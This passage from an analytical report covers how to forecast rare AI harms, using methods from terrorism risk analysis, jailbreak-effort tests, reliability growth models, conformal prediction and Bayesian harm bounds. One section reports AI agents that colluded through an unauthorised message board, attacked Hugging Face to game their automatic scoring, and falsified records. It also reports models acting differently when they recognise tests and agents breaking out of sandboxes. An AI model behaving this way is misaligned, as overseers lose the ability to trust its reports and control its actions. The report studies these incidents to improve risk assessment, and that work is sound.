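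The US National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised the department not to base decisions on it until it had corrected the faults. Some were mathematical errors, and others were disease models more detailed than the data could support. The more basic objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events. That is reasonable for storms, but terrorists watch what a government defends and change their plans. The council concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also criticised how the assessment handled repeated attacks, because a first attack would change every assumption in the model.

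*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that an assessment can change the risk it is meant to measure. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the government may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He carries out the third, so the attacks that the experts ranked as most likely now have no chance of happening.

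A different attacker, unsure what will work, might choose whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then prove correct, even a random one. The same ranking could therefore be entirely wrong or entirely right depending on how the attacker chooses, which the experts' calculation leaves out. An AI developer that publishes detailed results on where its safeguards are strong and weak could influence attackers in either way.

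Data on past attacks can mislead too, because they reflect who chose which attack. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented figures.

| Attackers | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with attack B than with attack A. B looks weaker in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A, which seems four times as likely to succeed. If everyone who used A switches to B and each group's success rate with B holds, about 919 of those 1,100 attacks will succeed instead of 505.

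Records of AI misuse could have the same flaw. If skilled attackers have so far concentrated on one kind of request, a low success rate for another kind may show only that few skilled people have tried it.

### Two targets and one budget

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, as another of Brown and Cox's examples shows. An attacker can strike one of two targets, say port cities A and B. An attack has a 30% chance of success on A and a 60% chance on B. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000.

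On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the standard analysis is to put everything into defending B. But suppose the attacker can scout B beforehand and find out whether the attack would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and he goes ahead. Otherwise he switches to A, where he still has a 30% chance. With B heavily protected, the expected number of deaths is

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

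With light protection for both it is

(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000

The table gives the expected deaths for each defence under three assumptions about what the attacker can learn. If he can scout both targets and finds that both attacks would work, he chooses A.

| Defence | He can learn nothing useful | He can scout B | He can scout both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
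| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The success rates of 30% and 60% are correct throughout, and both sides know them, but the defender doesn't know what the attacker will find out. Brown and Cox recommend listing the possibilities and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here, that defence is light protection for both, with at most 144,000 expected deaths.

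They also conclude from the example, less convincingly, that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can scout both targets, because he will sometimes give up. By their own figures, scouting helps the attacker. If he can learn nothing, he always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. If he can scout both targets, he attacks only 72% of the time but always succeeds, so his overall chance of success rises to 72%.

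A chapter of the 2008 review, the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, proposes a similar rule with three moves. The government chooses its defences d, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack a, and the government then does what it can, m, to limit the damage:

min over d, max over a, min over m of loss(d, a, m)

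Planning for an attacker who always finds the most harmful option requires no probability of attack. The committee admits that this approach is very conservative. It gives the worst expected damage from an attack, so a regulator can't use it to find the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

### The case for keeping attack probabilities

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the department's general approach against the National Research Council. They calculated terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage, much as SaferAI's ransomware model does.

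Ezell and colleagues agree that attackers adapt, but argue that an attack probability, like any other probability, depends on a state of knowledge. Analysts can estimate it for today's defences and today's terrorists, then estimate it again when the defences change. In their example of protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, analysts expected the countermeasures to discourage terrorists from trying. Ezell and colleagues would show officials the old and new estimates side by side, since it is nearly impossible to know whether a terrorist group has noticed a new defence.

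They also point out that governments will act on intelligence about attackers whether or not anyone puts numbers on it, and that expressing a probability in words can be worse than giving a number. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Its lead official, Sherman Kent, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

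In a reply, Brown and Cox wrote that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things that the analysts don't. Their evidence is the example of elite and ordinary attackers, in which the analysts could be perfectly calibrated on the data they had and still choose the wrong defence.

Ezell and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether a probability of attack is meaningful. "A 2% chance of attack this year, with present defences" is a sensible statement, and a wide range around the 2% could express how little anyone knows. But officials usually want the number to help them decide which defence to add, and adding one changes the number. An estimate for present defences isn't enough to make that choice without some account of how attackers will respond. Reassessment may also be too slow. A government might update its figures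 every year or two, which may be often enough for missiles at airports, but someone attacking an AI model can try a new approach within seconds of a refusal.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis tries to supply the missing account. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, presented it as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. The defender's expected loss from a defence d is

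Σ over a of π(a | d) × [Σ over s of p(s | d, a) × L(d, a, s)]

Here a is the attack, s is its outcome, p is the probability of the outcome and L is the loss. The important term is π(a | d), the probability that the attacker chooses a when the defence is d. The analyst calculates it from beliefs about what the attacker wants, knows and can do, whereas in a conventional analysis an expert would supply it directly.

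*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way to estimate the probability of an attack. The analyst puts probability distributions on the attacker's goals and beliefs about what will work. A computer draws one possible attacker from these distributions, works out that attacker's best move, and repeats the process many times. If 300 of 1,000 simulated attackers choose a certain attack, its estimated probability is 30%. When the defence changes, the analyst can rerun the simulation to update the probability of each attack.

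In the example of the two targets, suppose the defender gives a 50% probability to an attacker who can learn nothing useful, 30% to one who can scout B and 20% to one who can scout both. The expected toll is then about 152,000 with heavy protection for B and 132,000 with light protection for both. If the probabilities are instead 80%, 10% and 10%, the expected tolls are about 100,000 and 125,000, so heavy protection for B is better. When the two kinds of scouting are equally likely, heavy protection for B becomes the better choice once the defender is about two-thirds sure that the attacker can't scout. A defender following the worst-case rule would choose light protection for both, however unlikely the scouting was.

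That flexibility is the main advantage over game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows a good deal about the other's beliefs and calculates perfectly. Banks and colleagues complain that game theory's solutions tend to be pessimistic and expensive, because real opponents are often less ruthless and less calculating than the theory assumes. Their own method separates three kinds of uncertainty: randomness in outcomes, ignorance of facts such as the attacker's resources, and ignorance of how the attacker makes decisions, which they call concept uncertainty. The attacker might calculate carefully, copy what worked last time or choose at random.

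Concept uncertainty has no counterpart in fatigue analysis, and it is hard to put a range on. The analyst must also estimate what the attacker believes about the defender, and perhaps what the attacker thinks the defender believes about him. Banks and colleagues say every version of the method takes significant effort, and the probability of each attack is the hardest part to obtain. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) notes that people often ignore the attacker's response in practice, even at the highest levels of national security.

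For AI misuse, the method could improve a model such as SaferAI's, which assumes that defenders don't respond to attacks. It would replace the estimated number of attempts, which has little support, with several beliefs about the attackers that are also weakly supported but can be debated separately. The resulting interval would still describe the analyst's uncertainty about attackers, not a measured failure rate.

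### Hours of attack

Another option is to leave the attackers out of the statement and measure only how much work an attack takes. The AI Security Institute has done this by having experts attack models' safeguards and recording how long they took to find a universal jailbreak. In tests using requests related to biological weapons, it compared two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time and the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

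This looks much like a fatigue test. The failure is a universal jailbreak, the exposure is expert hours, and the conditions are a named model, a type of request and a level of access. The interval and the probability are missing because the institute gives only one time for each system, and a single time is little evidence of how much such times vary.

If the chance of success in each hour is constant, a single time of seven hours gives a rough 90% confidence interval of 2.3 to 136 hours for the average time to success. The estimated ratio of 40 between the two systems is also very imprecise, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 760. The second system still seems harder to break, especially since it required a new attack, while the first fell to a weakness that was already public.

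A successful attack also gives only an upper limit on the time an attack needs, in this case seven hours, whereas a developer making a safety claim wants to show a lower limit. The evidence for a lower limit comes from failed attacks, which are like the fatigue specimens that had not broken when the laboratory stopped the machine. Suppose a developer employs a red team to attack its own model, and the team works for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of success in each hour is constant, then by the rule of three that chance is below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

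A bound of one jailbreak per thousand hours is less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers can share the work. If the true rate were at the bound and 200 outsiders spent 20 hours each, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one jailbreak, which the others could then copy.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. An attacker who learns from each refusal may become more likely to succeed with every hour, while one who has run out of ideas becomes less likely to. Three hundred people working for ten hours each might all try the same obvious things, in which case their 3,000 hours would be poor evidence about one determined person who works for a year. The unit can change too, because an hour of work achieves more when the attacker has better AI tools, whereas a load cycle of a given stress is the same today as it was in 1951.

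Such a bound holds only under narrow conditions. The AI Security Institute found large differences between developers, with some recent systems falling to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The same model could also be much easier to break for requests outside biology, because developers have concentrated their defences on biology. More capable models weren't reliably better protected either. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

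On the other hand, the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to jailbreak a model than its experts did. After a jailbreak, an attacker would still have more to do before causing harm.

The difficulty of causing a failure can also be measured in money, which is easier to compare with an attacker's budget. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* how much it would cost to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI's testers didn't break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though they might have succeeded with a larger budget.

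An attacker who needs a model's help can also choose which model to attack. If one model would cost $1 million to break and an equally capable one costs $300, the attacker can get that help for $300. A bound for the first model may be correct and still make almost no difference to the risk of a catastrophe. The relevant figure for a government is the lowest cost of breaking any model capable enough to be dangerous.

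An effort bound stops being valid when its conditions change, and an attacker can change them deliberately. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it with only minutes of work. The developer can fix the weakness, which may make attacks harder again, but the old measurement doesn't apply to the new safeguards. If the model's weights become public, attackers can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer can't repair copies that other people hold.

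So a usable statement would need an expiry date and a list of events that end it early. It might be: "An expert with ordinary access has at most a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for biological requests within 40 hours, until the safeguards change or someone publishes a method." If experts succeed at a constant rate, supporting this at 95% confidence would take about 1,140 expert hours without a success. A large developer could afford that, and it is far more practical than demonstrating a catastrophe rate of one in a billion. The result would still be useful mainly for comparing safeguards. Similarly, the National Research Council says that red teams playing terrorists are a fairly cheap way to discover weaknesses but don't directly settle how to divide money between defences.

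### When the system is the adversary

The attacker in all these examples is a person outside the system. An AI agent can also work against the test or the restrictions its developer has set. It then counts as an adaptive adversary, whether or not it intends harm.

This happened on a large scale in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up communication through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into passing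 them. They recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those 700 were at most about 3.5% of the total. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Whether an agent took part depended heavily on whether it had met the others, so the overall percentage is a poor guide to what happened.

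A forecast based on the failure rate per agent can't distinguish agents that fail independently from agents that attack together, which is much more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that each of 533 agents has, on average, a 0.09% chance of joining an attack during a test. If the agents act independently, about one will join in every two tests, and more than five will join in the same test only about once in 100,000 tests. Now suppose that conditions favouring an attack arise in one test in 1,000, and that 90% of the agents then join. The average chance for each agent is still 0.09%, but about 480 agents attack together once in 1,000 tests.

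These agents were even less independent than trials in ordinary testing, where similar inputs might produce similar errors. They shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the results. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A developer who tests 3,000 isolated agents therefore has evidence only about agents working alone. To bound the probability of failure for groups using the rule of three, the developer would have to count each group as one trial.

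The agents also interfered with the evidence. They wrongly believed that scoring would include a check of their records to see how they had solved their tasks, and they looked for ways to falsify those records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined and couldn't rule out having missed others. Any bound on the probability of failure calculated from tests with no observed failures depends on someone noticing failures when they happen, which is harder to guarantee when the system being tested can alter the record.

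These figures describe one unusual episode. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the impossible tasks gave agents a strong reason to cheat. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The investigators also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The 90% figure therefore shouldn't be used in forecasts for other models, but the episode does show more generally that agents can fail together in large numbers, even when their developer has planned on keeping them separate.

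The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes another such case, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of the institute's cyber evaluations. The institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work. Incidents like this weaken an assumption behind all the testing arguments, that a failure during a test is harmless. When agents can reach the outside world, the thousands of runs needed for a tight bound also put people at risk.

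The AI Security Institute also reported in 2025 that models had in a few cases noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. If a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in them, only the remaining tests reveal how it acts when it suspects nothing. After n tests without a failure, the bound on its failure rate in unsuspecting moments is about

3 / [n × (1 − r)]

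With 3,000 tests and r at 90%, the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and if the model recognises every test there is no bound. The original 1 in 1,000 would still hold for real use if the model mistook real use for a test as often as it recognised tests. To find out, the developer would have to measure how often the model makes that mistake.

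## What goes wrong when the failure rate keeps changing?

A failure rate can be correct when a developer measures it and badly wrong a year later, because the models, their safeguards and the ways people use them all change. Statisticians have methods for processes that change over time, but these need a steady trend, a stream of observed outcomes, or a list of theories that includes the true one. Forecasters of severe AI harm rarely have any of these. Putting an expiry date on the forecast is a cruder remedy but much easier to apply.

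### How a small rate adds up

If λ(t) is the failure rate at time t, the probability of at least one failure by time T is

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt)

The integral adds up the failure rate over the whole period. If the rate stays at 1% a year for three years, the integral is 0.03 and the probability of a failure is about 3%. If the rate starts at 1% a year and doubles every six months, then λ(t) = 0.01 × 4^t, with t in years. The integral over the same three years is 0.01 × (4³ − 1) / ln 4, or about 0.45, and the probability is about 37%.

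Most of that risk comes in the third year. The chance of a failure is about 2% in the first year, 8% in the second and 29% in the third, assuming no failure before then. The total risk depends heavily on how fast the failure rate grows. Over the same three years, the probability of a failure is 10% if the rate doubles once a year and 91% if it doubles every four months.

A first year without a failure provides almost no evidence about whether the failure rate is constant or doubling every six months. The chance of such a year is 99.0% if the rate is constant and 97.9% if it is doubling.

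### Where the changes come from

The most obvious source of change is a new model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the model roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans for flaws. This ability is useful to both defenders and attackers.

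Changes to safeguards can also change the failure rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The same weights can therefore have different failure rates, depending on the safeguards. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the requests that were no longer blocked were mostly harmless. The number of blocks alone can't show this, because it would also fall if more harmful requests were getting through.

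More users and more autonomy raise the yearly failure rate even if the model stays the same, because they add exposure. Changes in the society around the model can also move the rate. Mozilla has been fixing Firefox with help from successive Claude models, and each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. An attacker with last year's model would find less to exploit in Firefox now, but might find more in a company that has since connected its old systems to the internet.

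### Rates can fall as well as rise

In Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, the share of scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anyone who assumed that more capable models always misbehave more would have forecast an increase.

The yearly number of incidents could still have gone up. Suppose a company runs ten times as many tasks with the newer model and leaves twice the share of them unsupervised. If only unsupervised misbehaviour does damage, and the test results carry over to real work, the company will have about 1.6 times as many harmful incidents as before (10 × 2 × 3.1/39).

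A model's failure rate can depend as much on how an operator sets it up as on which model it is. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which agents do routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. A cut that large would lower a model's rate from 30% to about 1% with no change to its weights.

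A measured rate can also describe a set-up that people have stopped using. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cyber test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 11% to 35%. But the AI Security Institute had given the model internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is, and the model ran without Fable's cyber safeguards. The interval applies only to that combination of conditions.

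### Why each release can leave the domain of calibration

A new AI model can fall outside the domain of calibration, which is the set of conditions that the old data cover. This can happen even if the developer runs the same tests, because the link between test results and real harm may have changed. For example, a score that meant a model was harmless in practice when it gave up easily may not mean that for a model that keeps trying for days.

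Car makers have a similar problem when they predict how a new design will behave in a crash. Szabó describes each tuned computer model of a vehicle as a point in a space with one dimension for each adjustable parameter. Several designs form a cluster of points, and engineers can, "with many caveats", predict how an untested design that lies between them will behave. These predictions are difficult because crashes are highly non-linear and a few points cover very little of a space with many dimensions. Frontier AI models are harder still to forecast. Developers usually release a new model because it is more capable than its predecessors, so it is likely to lie outside the cluster in at least one direction that matters, and the forecaster has to extrapolate.

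Even a test of the new model can be slightly out of date. METR (2026) published its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations dated from 23 September and were of an early version. A failure rate that doubled every six months would grow by about 20% in that time.

### Reliability growth models

Software engineers have long used reliability growth models for products that change during testing. These models assume that a program contains a number of faults, that each fault causes failures at random, and that engineers try to fix each fault once it causes a failure. The times between failures then tend to get longer, and the models extrapolate that trend.

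One of the simplest, the Goel–Okumoto model, supposes that there are N faults at the start and that each is equally likely to show up in any hour, with probability b. The failure rate after t hours is

λ(t) = N × b × e^(−bt)

With 100 faults and b = 1/10,000, the program at first fails about once in 100 hours. After 50,000 hours of testing and fixing, it should fail about once in 15,000 hours. If an update then replaces much of the program and adds 100 new faults, the true rate goes back to one failure in 100 hours. The model's forecast is then about 150 times too low until failures start to occur.

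Zhao and colleagues tried eight growth models on data from 51 months of Waymo's tests of driverless cars. The data included 528 disengagements, in which control passed from the car to a human driver. After each one, the researchers used the models to forecast the median distance to the next. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the researchers compared past forecasts with the actual distances and adjusted new forecasts to correct the error. For example, if only 20% of the distances had fallen below a model's 30% point, that point was too low and needed to move up.

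After this recalibration, most of the models gave a median of roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Goel–Okumoto remained an optimistic outlier and was less accurate over the last hundred or so disengagements, probably because it unrealistically assumes that all faults are equally easy to find.

The method is useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using it to certify that serious failures are very rare. A good record of past forecasts gives little confidence in the forecast after the latest change, which is the one that matters. That change might have raised the failure rate sharply, and the growth model can't reflect this until the next failure. Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety. As a car improves, its human driver may pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary, so the number of disengagements could fall while the danger rises.

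An AI developer could apply growth models to common, minor failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, but it has no series of past catastrophes to fit them to. A new AI model also adds new ways to fail while removing old faults, because it can do things its predecessor couldn't.

### Conformal prediction when the data drift

Conformal prediction builds a prediction interval from the past errors of any forecasting method, without needing a trend or assuming a shape for the errors' distribution. Suppose an analyst forecasts the number of minor AI incidents at a company each week, and has the errors for 99 weeks that weren't used to fit the model. If the 90th smallest error is 4 incidents, the 90% interval for next week is the forecast plus or minus 4.

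This works if the 100 weeks are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change the probability of the data. Next week's error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, and has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If incidents are becoming harder to predict, next week's error is more likely to be one of the largest, and the interval will miss too often.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give recent errors more weight than old ones and calculate how much coverage can be lost. When observations are independent, the loss is at most

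2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on past week i, between 0 and 1. The distance dᵢ is the largest difference between any event's probability in week i and its probability next week. It is 0 if the two weeks have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap.

If the distribution moves by at most ε each week, and each week counts ρ times as much as the one after it, the chance that the interval contains the outcome is at most 2ε / (1 − ρ) below its stated level. With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, that is 2 percentage points, so a 90% interval will contain the outcome at least 88% of the time.

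Rare events are much harder because estimating them takes more past data, and the older data come from a world that has since changed. With ρ = 0.99, the past weeks count for less than 99 full weeks in total, which isn't enough to locate an error that happens once in 1,000. A 99.9% interval would have to be infinitely wide. Raising ρ to just above 0.999 gives the analyst enough data, but the possible loss of coverage then exceeds 20 points, so the guarantee for the "99.9%" interval drops below 80%.

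Sudden changes are worse. If the distribution jumped k observations ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, this limit is 37 percentage points after 100 observations and 5 after 300. At the moment of the jump it is 100 points, so there is no guarantee.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, with a target of 90%. The last column shows the results when they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the forecasting model.

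| Data | Equal weights | Recent errors weighted | Forecasting model weighted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity transfers | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |

These are averages over time, so they partly hide how steeply the equal-weight method's coverage dropped after each sudden change. In another test, the researchers used voting results from US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict those elsewhere, and the ordinary method's coverage fell to 74%. They note that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case is nothing like the old data.

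The analyst can adjust for a changing failure rate when only the mix of inputs has changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each past case by how much more or less common its kind has become. If requests about chemistry have doubled as a share of the total, each past chemistry request counts double. The method requires an accurate estimate of the new mix. It also assumes that the system responds to each kind of request as it did before, so it could handle a new group of users but not a new model.

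### Learning from each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. If α is the target miss rate and αₜ is the setting used at time t, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. A lower setting gives a wider interval. With a 10% target and the step size they used, γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

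After T outcomes, the average miss rate is certain to be within

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

of the target, however the world has behaved. Starting from α₁ = 10%, the margin is 181/T. Guaranteeing a miss rate between 9% and 11% therefore takes 18,100 outcomes, or about 72 years of daily stock-market data. The method did much better than this in practice. On share prices, it kept its coverage close to 90% over two-year windows, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed setting failed.

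The update needs errₜ, so somebody has to observe each outcome before the next forecast. Share prices arrive daily, but an AI failure can stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real system. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the transcripts that showed this. The company came across them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found the incident by scanning them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An adaptive method running between January and August would have counted the January test as a success and narrowed its interval.

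The guarantee also covers only the average. A forecaster can meet a 90% target with intervals that contain the outcome in nine quiet years and miss it in the tenth, when the catastrophe comes. The method widens the next interval, but only after the damage. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise states that when the shift is arbitrary and unknown, this approach guarantees coverage only on average over the stream of data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the weighted approach from misses to the expected size of a loss, which is closer to what a regulator wants, but it still depends on past data resembling the present.

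### Bayesian bounds on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues try to bound the chance of harm from each action an AI proposes, so that a separate program can block the risky ones. They start with a list of theories about how the world works, give each a prior probability and update the probabilities as data arrive.

Suppose three theories remain. Theory A has a 90% probability of being true and implies a 0.1% chance of harm from some action. Theory B has a 9% probability and implies a 1% chance of harm, and theory C has a 1% probability and implies a 20% chance. An ordinary Bayesian forecast averages the three chances of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, and gives about 0.4%. If C is true, that is 50 times too low. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest chance of harm from any theory that is still plausible, which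 is 20% if C counts as plausible.

When the observations are independent and identically distributed, the true theory's probability approaches 100% as data accumulate. After enough data, the analyst can multiply each theory's probability by its chance of harm, pick the theory with the highest product, and use that theory's chance of harm as a bound. The theorem proves that some amount of data is enough, but not how much.

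Without that assumption, the true theory may never come to dominate, but there is at least a 95% chance that its probability never falls below one-twentieth of its prior. This is because the inverse of its probability behaves like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a share had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, people could expect to profit by buying it and selling if it reached that price.

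The analyst can therefore rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory is kept if its probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If c is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest chance of harm among the theories kept is a valid upper bound at every point in time. For δ = 5% and a true theory with a prior of 10%, c must be below 0.5%. Theory C has 1% of the total, so it is kept and the bound is 20%. To drop C and lower the bound to 1%, the analyst would have to justify a prior above 20% for the true theory.

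This is the only one of these methods that gives a bound for each decision while the data change, but the true theory must be on the list from the start, and it must describe how things change as well as how they are now. The bound can still hold if the failure rate doubles with every release, as long as the list includes a theory that describes this, but the theorem gives no protection against a change that none of the theories describes. A longer list is more likely to include the right theory, but it spreads the prior over more theories, so c has to be smaller and the bound becomes more cautious.

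Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simple game with ten possible actions, in which the player dies if a reward exceeds a threshold. The rewards had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires c to be below about 0.00005. When c was very low, the program blocked almost every action, and the player rarely died but earned little. When c was close to 1, the program blocked few actions and the player often died. Values in between did about as well as the ordinary Bayesian average. When c was high, the bounds held for most actions overall but were usually too low for dangerous ones.

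A limit on the risk of each action can also allow more total risk than it seems to. In this game, 25 actions in a row, each with a 10% chance of death, give a 93% chance of dying.

For a real AI, the number of theories would be enormous, and a neural network would have to estimate their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the risk that the agent will learn to exploit errors in the estimates. It may also be impossible to tell "harm occurred" from "harm was recorded" using the data, since the two match until a person or an agent tampers with the record. They partly address this by treating tampering as a harm and trying to block the first instance.

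### Expiry dates and triggers

An expiry date limits how much a failure rate can change while people still rely on an estimate of it. The table compares a constant rate of 1% a year with one that starts at 1% and doubles every six months.

| Period covered | Chance of a failure, constant rate | Chance of a failure, doubling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| 6 months | 0.50% | 0.72% |
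| 1 year | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 years | 3.0% | 37% |

Someone who wrongly assumes a constant rate makes a small error over three months and a disastrous one over three years. If the shortest plausible doubling time is D, and users can tolerate a rate that is up to m times the stated one, the statement should expire after

D × log₂ m

If the failure rate doubles every six months, it reaches a tolerance of 1.5 times its starting value in about three and a half months. The forecaster still has to choose the doubling time, D, by judging how fast AI and its uses could change.

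A re-estimation trigger ends the statement early when a named event occurs. Sensible triggers for a frontier model include a new version, a change to the safeguards, access to new tools, a doubling in use and a newly published attack. An incident at another company can also be a trigger. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber tests. By 30 July, Anthropic had reported three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. A written trigger would make such a review mandatory.

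Triggers can also be numerical. Suppose a developer states that an agent has at most one near miss per 1,000 tasks, and promises a new estimate if there are four or more in any batch of 1,000. If near misses are independent and the true rate is exactly one per 1,000, the trigger will go off by mistake in about 2% of batches. If the rate rises tenfold, it will almost certainly go off in the first batch. But if the rate triples, the chance of it going off in the first batch is only 35%, so a moderate increase could go unnoticed for several batches. A trigger that counts catastrophes themselves is useless, because it can't go off until one has happened.

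Both devices work only if someone can make a new estimate when the old one expires. A developer can measure jailbreak times or sandbox behaviour again in days or weeks, but showing that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1% takes about 300 years of operation without a catastrophe, by the rule of three. If the old evidence no longer applies, an honest new estimate may have a much higher upper bound, and a developer with a product to sell will be tempted to renew the old number.

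Neither an expiry date nor a trigger helps with a change that is both sudden and hidden. An attacker who finds a new method may keep it secret, so the failure rate will jump without any noticeable event. The risk can also continue long after the forecast expires. A regulator can ground an aircraft when its approval lapses, but if a model's weights are public, people can keep running their copies.

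## Can such forecasts be checked, and how have earlier ones done?

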